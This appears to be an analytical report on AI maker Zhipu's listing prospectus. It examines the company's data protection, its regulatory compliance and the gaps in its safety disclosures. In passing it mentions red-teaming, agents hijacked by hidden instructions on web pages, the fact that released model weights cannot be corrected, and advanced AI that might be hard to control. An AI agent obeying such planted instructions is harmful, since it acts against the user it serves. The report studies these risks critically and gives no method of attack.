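Neither the data protection risk factor nor the company's account of its privacy practices mentions this finding. Zhipu may have corrected the app in the seven months before the prospectus. The omission may also be consistent with the company's legal statement, which covers "material" penalties and pending or threatened proceedings, since a public notice from a testing centre may count as neither. Such findings were not rare. In a separate campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025, the authorities dealt with over 3,500 violations in about two months (Jiang, 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*). The finding was therefore not necessarily serious for the business, but it directly concerned a practice that Zhipu described to investors as compliant, and Zhipu could have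 disclosed it in one sentence.

Zhipu is more open about the weaknesses of its training data. It warns that it may be unable to filter or anonymise all personal information from outside sources because of the limits of current technology. The national standard is strict on this point. An assessor takes at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and every item with personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. Even if only one item in 1,000 broke this rule, the chance of a clean sample would be about 2%:

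0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

Zhipu stores data from its Chinese services in China and personal information from its overseas website, Z.ai, in Singapore. Some technical data from the overseas site, such as browser versions and session lengths, went to its Chinese companies for processing. Its Chinese lawyers advise that these transfers do not trigger China's rules on sending data abroad. Zhipu has certificates for information security and privacy management, which support its claim to have the right procedures but do not rule out mistakes in a particular app.

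The listing did not require a cybersecurity review, in which officials examine risks to national security. Platforms with personal data on more than one million users must apply for a review before listing in a foreign country, but Zhipu's lawyers advise that Hong Kong does not count as foreign under this rule. The authorities had also not classified Zhipu as an operator of critical infrastructure, a status that could make its purchases of network products subject to review. Zhipu warns that the authorities might classify it this way later or start a review on their own initiative.

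### On-premise customers and public model weights

On-premise deployment, in which Zhipu installs a model on the customer's own machines, brought in 84.8% of revenue in the first half of 2025. Much of this business may fall outside the Interim Measures. For example, a bank that uses a GLM model only to help its staff is not offering a service to the public. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) explains that the exemption for such uses was a deliberate change from the draft rules and eased companies' worries about using AI internally.

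If the bank instead uses the same model in a chatbot for the public, it would probably be the provider, with its own duties to file or register the service and control its content. Zhipu's contracts reflect this division, since customers certify that they will use its products lawfully. Zhipu could still have duties of its own. 解 and colleagues note that the deep synthesis provisions also require companies that supply the technology for services with public opinion attributes to file their algorithms. Zhipu applies these provisions only to its cloud products and does not discuss whether it is a technical supplier to on-premise customers.

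Zhipu has released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of most of its own models, and developers had downloaded them more than 45 million times by 22 December 2025. A provider can meet the duties of a content producer only if it can stop a model from generating illegal content and retrain it. Zhipu can do this for Qingyan, but not for a copy on someone else's server. A company that uses such a copy for a public chatbot in mainland China takes on the duties of a provider. The Interim Measures do not apply if the company serves only people outside mainland China.

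Zhipu counts about 80 million devices, such as phones, computers and cars, that use its technology. For models that run on the device itself, the national standard requires a local safety filter, safety logs and updates whenever the device connects to a network. How much of this work Zhipu must do depends on its agreements with the manufacturers. Zhipu does not describe those agreements in its account of the AI rules.

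Zhipu's business has since moved towards the services that these rules cover most clearly. Online customers drove its growth in 2026, and the national standard counts access through a programming interface as a service. The prospectus's description of Zhipu as a company that mainly installs models for private use was therefore becoming outdated within months.

### Labelling and newer rules

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content in two ways. One label must be visible to users, such as a line of text or a symbol, and the other must be in the file, such as metadata or a digital watermark. Zhipu says it adds both wherever the rules require them. It describes these rules in its regulatory chapter but does not name them in the AI risk factor.

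解 and colleagues report that in 2026 China issued further measures, covering AI services that imitate human interaction. Zhipu sells voice and video-call models, so the measures could affect it or its customers, depending on how they use those models.

China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The amendments added a provision on AI and raised the maximum fines. They took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date of the prospectus. Zhipu's summary of the law gives dates only for the original version, which China adopted in 2016 and brought into force in 2017.

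## What does Zhipu say about the safety and governance of its models?

In the prospectus, Zhipu calls safety its "fundamental priority" and describes how it trains, tests and monitors its models. It gives few results, and most of the outside evidence it cites concerns how often the models make things up. In the chapter on its business, Zhipu acknowledges that AI could cause a catastrophe, but its risk factors on misuse and advanced AI deal with lost customers, lawsuits and wasted investment. In 2024 it signed international commitments that call for a public safety framework, but it is unclear whether it has published one.

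### Practices, plans and aims

In its environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosures, Zhipu says it has a "systematic and multi-layered governance framework" to make its algorithms transparent to regulators and its use of AI responsible. It makes broader promises in a separate statement of safety and ethics principles. Both texts mix current practices with intentions.

| Claim | Status | Measure or outside check |
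|---|---|---|
| Explainability as a core principle of model design | Described as current practice | None given |
| Documents that explain system design, data flows and decision logic to regulators | Current practice | None given |
| Technical reports and academic papers on its models | Current practice | Outsiders can read them |
| Open release of most of its own models | Current practice | Over 50 models by mid-2025, which outsiders can test |
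| Reducing bias in data selection, training, testing and monitoring | Current practice | None given |
| Low hallucination rates | Reported result | Public leaderboards |
| Strategy and ESG Committee | Already set up | No account of its decisions |
| ESG policy, task force and outside consultants | Plans | None yet |
| Predictable, controlled behaviour "under all conditions" | Aim | None given |

Open release is the most useful of these to outsiders because anyone can download a GLM model, study its inner workings and test it without Zhipu's permission. But outsiders cannot learn from the weights alone what data Zhipu used, what tests it ran before release or what the results were.

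Zhipu's claim about explainability is harder to accept. The company says it uses model designs with "clear decision paths", so that it can trace how key outputs arise. Its flagship model in the prospectus, GLM-4.5, has 355 billion parameters, and researchers can explain only fragments of how a model of that size reaches an answer. Zhipu can document the structure of its systems and the data that flows through them, but this reveals less than tracing how an output arises.

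Some of the wording, such as explainable "matching algorithms" and "fairness in matching results", would suit a recruitment site. Zhipu did build a recruitment assistant for the job site Zhaopin, but matching is a small part of what a general-purpose language model does. The passage gives no example of a bias that Zhipu found in a GLM model and reduced.

### Hallucination rates and the safety index

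The main safety figures in the prospectus are hallucination rates, which measure how often a model makes false or unsupported statements. On one public leaderboard in September 2025, GLM-4.5 had the second-lowest rate in the world and the lowest in China. Knowledge Atlas Technology says in the summary of the post-hearing draft that the leaderboard's test counts how often models invent answers to intentionally misleading questions.

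Zhipu also cites results from the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, a program that checks whether a model's summary of a document is faithful to the original:

| GLM model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.3 | 9.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.3 | 9.5% |

The newer models' rates are about seven times as high, but this does not prove that they are less reliable, because the test had changed. Zhipu gives the 1.3% rate in its safety principles, where it is the lowest in a table of 15 models. It gives the higher rates among its operating data, without competitors' figures. An investor therefore can't tell whether Zhipu's models were improving or how the newer ones compared with their rivals.

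Hallucinations matter to a bank or hospital that relies on a model's answers. But how often a model hallucinates is a poor measure of the danger of misuse, because a more accurate model is also more useful to someone planning a crime, unless it refuses to help.

Zhipu also notes that it was the only Chinese company in the 2024 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. It presents its inclusion as recognition, but the index grades companies, and inclusion is not an endorsement. Zhipu received a D overall, placing fourth of six companies. The highest grade was a C.

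### Testing and release

Zhipu gives more detail about how it develops its models. The steps that bear on safety are:

1. It filters offensive and low-quality material out of the training data.
2. It trains the model on instructions and answers written by people.
3. Reviewers rate the model's answers for safety, accuracy, usefulness and relevance. Zhipu uses these ratings to train a second model, which then guides further training of the first.
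4. It tests the model with artificial test cases and "adversarial prompt sets", which are requests designed to expose weaknesses.
5. It releases an update to a small group of users first and watches for errors and other unintended effects before releasing it more widely.

This is a credible outline of standard methods, and Zhipu shows other signs of safety work. It has a patent, applied for in December 2024, on a method for evaluating the safety of language models. It also runs a laboratory with Tsinghua and Peking universities whose research covers security, ethical alignment and "super-intelligence technologies".

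The adversarial prompts are a form of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhipu says it uses them to assess robustness, fairness and compliance with rules. It does not say how many prompts it uses, how often its models fail or whether outsiders take part. It also does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In its account of development, Zhipu sets no level of risk at which it would delay or cancel a release.

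That last omission matters more for Zhipu than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. A gradual release works when the developer can withdraw a faulty update, but Zhipu cannot withdraw downloaded copies of GLM-4.5. It also has limited ability to monitor models on customers' own machines, because it looks at data there only for maintenance and with the customer's consent. Most of the protection for these models has to come from tests before release, and Zhipu reports no test results.

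Protecting model weights from theft matters only for models that Zhipu has not released, because anyone can download the weights of its open models. The company describes encryption, access controls, staff confidentiality agreements and a certified information security system. These measures probably help to protect unreleased weights, although Zhipu discusses them mainly in connection with personal data and never mentions weights specifically.

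### Agents and incidents

An AI agent can do more direct harm than a chatbot because it acts on the user's behalf and, in Zhipu's words, "without constant human input". Zhipu's main agent, AutoGLM, operates a phone or computer through the screen, much like a person. It can order food, book hotels and comment on social media posts, and a more advanced version can compare products and buy one. The August 2025 version works in the cloud while the user does something else, so the user may not be watching when it makes a mistake.

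Such mistakes were probably common. Zhipu tested AutoGLM on frequent tasks in seven Chinese apps and reports success rates of 70% to 100% on most of them. It does not separate harmless failures, such as giving up on a coffee order, from those that could cost the user money, such as booking the wrong hotel.

Zhipu's descriptions of AutoGLM cover accuracy and recovery from errors. They do not mention spending limits, a requirement to ask the user before paying, or defences against web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, though the product may have some of these controls. Zhipu comes closest to discussing such controls in its plans for education and healthcare, where it is working on models that use outside tools "in a controllable manner" and follow safety policies strictly.

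If something goes wrong, Zhipu promises to act quickly, explain the problem publicly and prevent it from happening again. It has a more specific procedure for data breaches, which it will report to the authorities and affected users as the law requires. For other AI failures, it does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for disclosure or give a channel for outside reports. It says it had no material product liability claims, quality problems or customer complaints up to 22 December 2025. That is reassuring about its customers, but it might not reflect harm to other people, such as victims of fraud committed with a downloaded model.

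### The risk factor on flaws and misuse

Zhipu warns investors that flaws in AI or misuse of it, by the company or by others, could have a material adverse effect on its business. It names biased applications, breaches of privacy and violations of personality rights, which protect things like a person's name and image. It then describes the consequences for itself:

- bad publicity and lower public acceptance of AI
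- customers who decide against using it
- lawsuits and administrative proceedings
- closer attention from regulators

If a criminal used a GLM model to write software that shut down a hospital's computers, the harm covered by this risk factor would be the damage to Zhipu's reputation, any legal action and the loss of business. As is normal for a risk factor, the hospital's own losses would matter only if they affected the company.

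Even for shareholders, the warning is incomplete. Zhipu admits that its measures against misuse may not always work, but does not explain here that it cannot switch off or correct a model once it is published. It also does not distinguish frequent, minor harms from rare, severe ones that could threaten the whole company. It discloses elsewhere in the prospectus that it has no product liability insurance, so it would have to pay any successful claim itself. Investors have to connect these facts to see how large the losses could be.

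### The risk factor on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Zhipu has pursued AGI since its founding but warns that the company and its competitors may never achieve it. If progress stalls, the commercial benefits may not justify the time and money spent. This risk factor describes achieving AGI only as a source of growth and "substantial benefits" for the industry.

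This one-sidedness is more striking given Zhipu's own definition of AGI as a path with five stages. Zhipu says it has developed models for the first three (basic training in language, alignment and reasoning, and self-learning). It says it is advancing towards the fourth, in which machines develop "their own attitudes and emotions" without human supervision, and the fifth, in which they become conscious. In another risk factor, it warns investors that it might not reach these stages, but it does not warn that a machine with its own attitudes might be hard to control.

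In the Business chapter, Zhipu writes of "profound risks" in building machines that emulate human intelligence, and says that AI handled wrongly "could lead to grave harm, even catastrophe". The statement is frank for a company selling shares, but brief. Zhipu also mentions the culture of communities and the wellbeing of individuals. It does not explain how a catastrophe might happen or which of its safety measures would prevent one.

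The prospectus acknowledges danger from advanced AI, but not in its risk factor on AGI. Zhipu could have repeated the warning there, since a catastrophe caused by AI would also hurt its shareholders. The company may have left the warning out because such an event seemed remote or hard to describe in financial terms.

### Board oversight

Zhipu's board is responsible for risk management and internal controls. Three of its nine directors are independent. They took office on the date of the prospectus, so they had not yet overseen the company. One of them, Yang Qiang, is an AI researcher who has led a university computer science department and a Huawei laboratory, which should help him question management on technical matters.

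Below the board, Zhipu describes a committee for export controls and another for cybersecurity and data compliance, but none for AI safety. The nearest equivalent is the Strategy and ESG Committee, which oversees the company's ESG initiatives. Its responsibilities probably include the AI governance framework, since Zhipu places that framework among its ESG disclosures. But Zhipu does not say in the prospectus whether the committee reviews test results or can stop a release.

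The planned ESG task force will assess risks every year and report to the committee. Zhipu's examples of possible metrics include renewable energy use, emissions from employees' flights and drinking water per square foot, but none of the examples measures model safety. The only numerical targets are also environmental. Zhipu aims to cut its electricity use and related emissions by 5% relative to revenue by 2027, and its waste by 2%. These targets cover its offices, which used 82 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, but not the rented data centres where it trains its models.

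A similar target for AI safety would be harder to set because risk has no agreed unit. Zhipu could still have reported, for example, the share of adversarial prompts that produced a harmful answer.

### The Seoul commitments

The clearest outside standard for Zhipu's safety disclosures is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and 15 other organisations agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. The commitments are voluntary. Signatories promised to develop and deploy their most advanced models responsibly and to publish a safety framework showing how they do so, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

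The law firm Freshfields explains what the framework should contain. Each company has to set out:

- how it will measure the risks of its frontier models
- the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable if it took no measures to reduce it
- how it will keep risks below those thresholds

Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

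In the prospectus, Zhipu summarises the commitments as managing risks effectively, being accountable for safety and being appropriately transparent. This is accurate, but it leaves out the thresholds, the promise not to proceed and the published framework, the parts outsiders could most easily check. The summit in France took place in February 2025, more than ten months before the prospectus. Zhipu cites its signature as evidence of its commitment to safety, but does not mention publishing a framework. Zhipu may have published one elsewhere, perhaps in Chinese or under another title, but there is no clear sign of it.

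Zhipu was also among the first companies to sign a Chinese industry body's safety commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. Signatories promise to assess the risks of frontier uses such as agents and to share their research publicly. The Carnegie Endowment notes that these commitments closely resemble those made in Seoul, including a promise to use red-teaming to identify severe threats. Zhipu's statement of safety principles mentions the Seoul commitments but not the Chinese ones, although the Chinese ones apply more directly to AutoGLM.

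Zhipu could reply that a prospectus is written for investors and need not describe all of the company's safety work. This is a good answer to some of the criticism, because few shareholders would read a full report on red-teaming, and details of how a model failed could help people misuse it. The omission is also weak evidence that Zhipu hasn't done the work. The company may run dangerous-capability tests and describe them in technical reports, or keep the results private.

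The reply is less convincing for the framework. Zhipu used its safety record to promote itself to investors and described the "security and reliability" of its models as unparalleled, so it had reason to support that claim. The prospectus also had room for detailed accounts of Zhipu's export controls and office lighting. Zhipu could have told investors in one sentence whether the framework existed and where to find it, without revealing anything dangerous.

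Zhipu's annual report for 2025 includes a corporate governance report but no separate chapter on ESG. Hong Kong allows companies to publish ESG reports separately, so Zhipu may still have produced one. An ESG report would be the natural place for the company to say whether the planned policy and task force now exist, and whether their work extends to the safety of the models.
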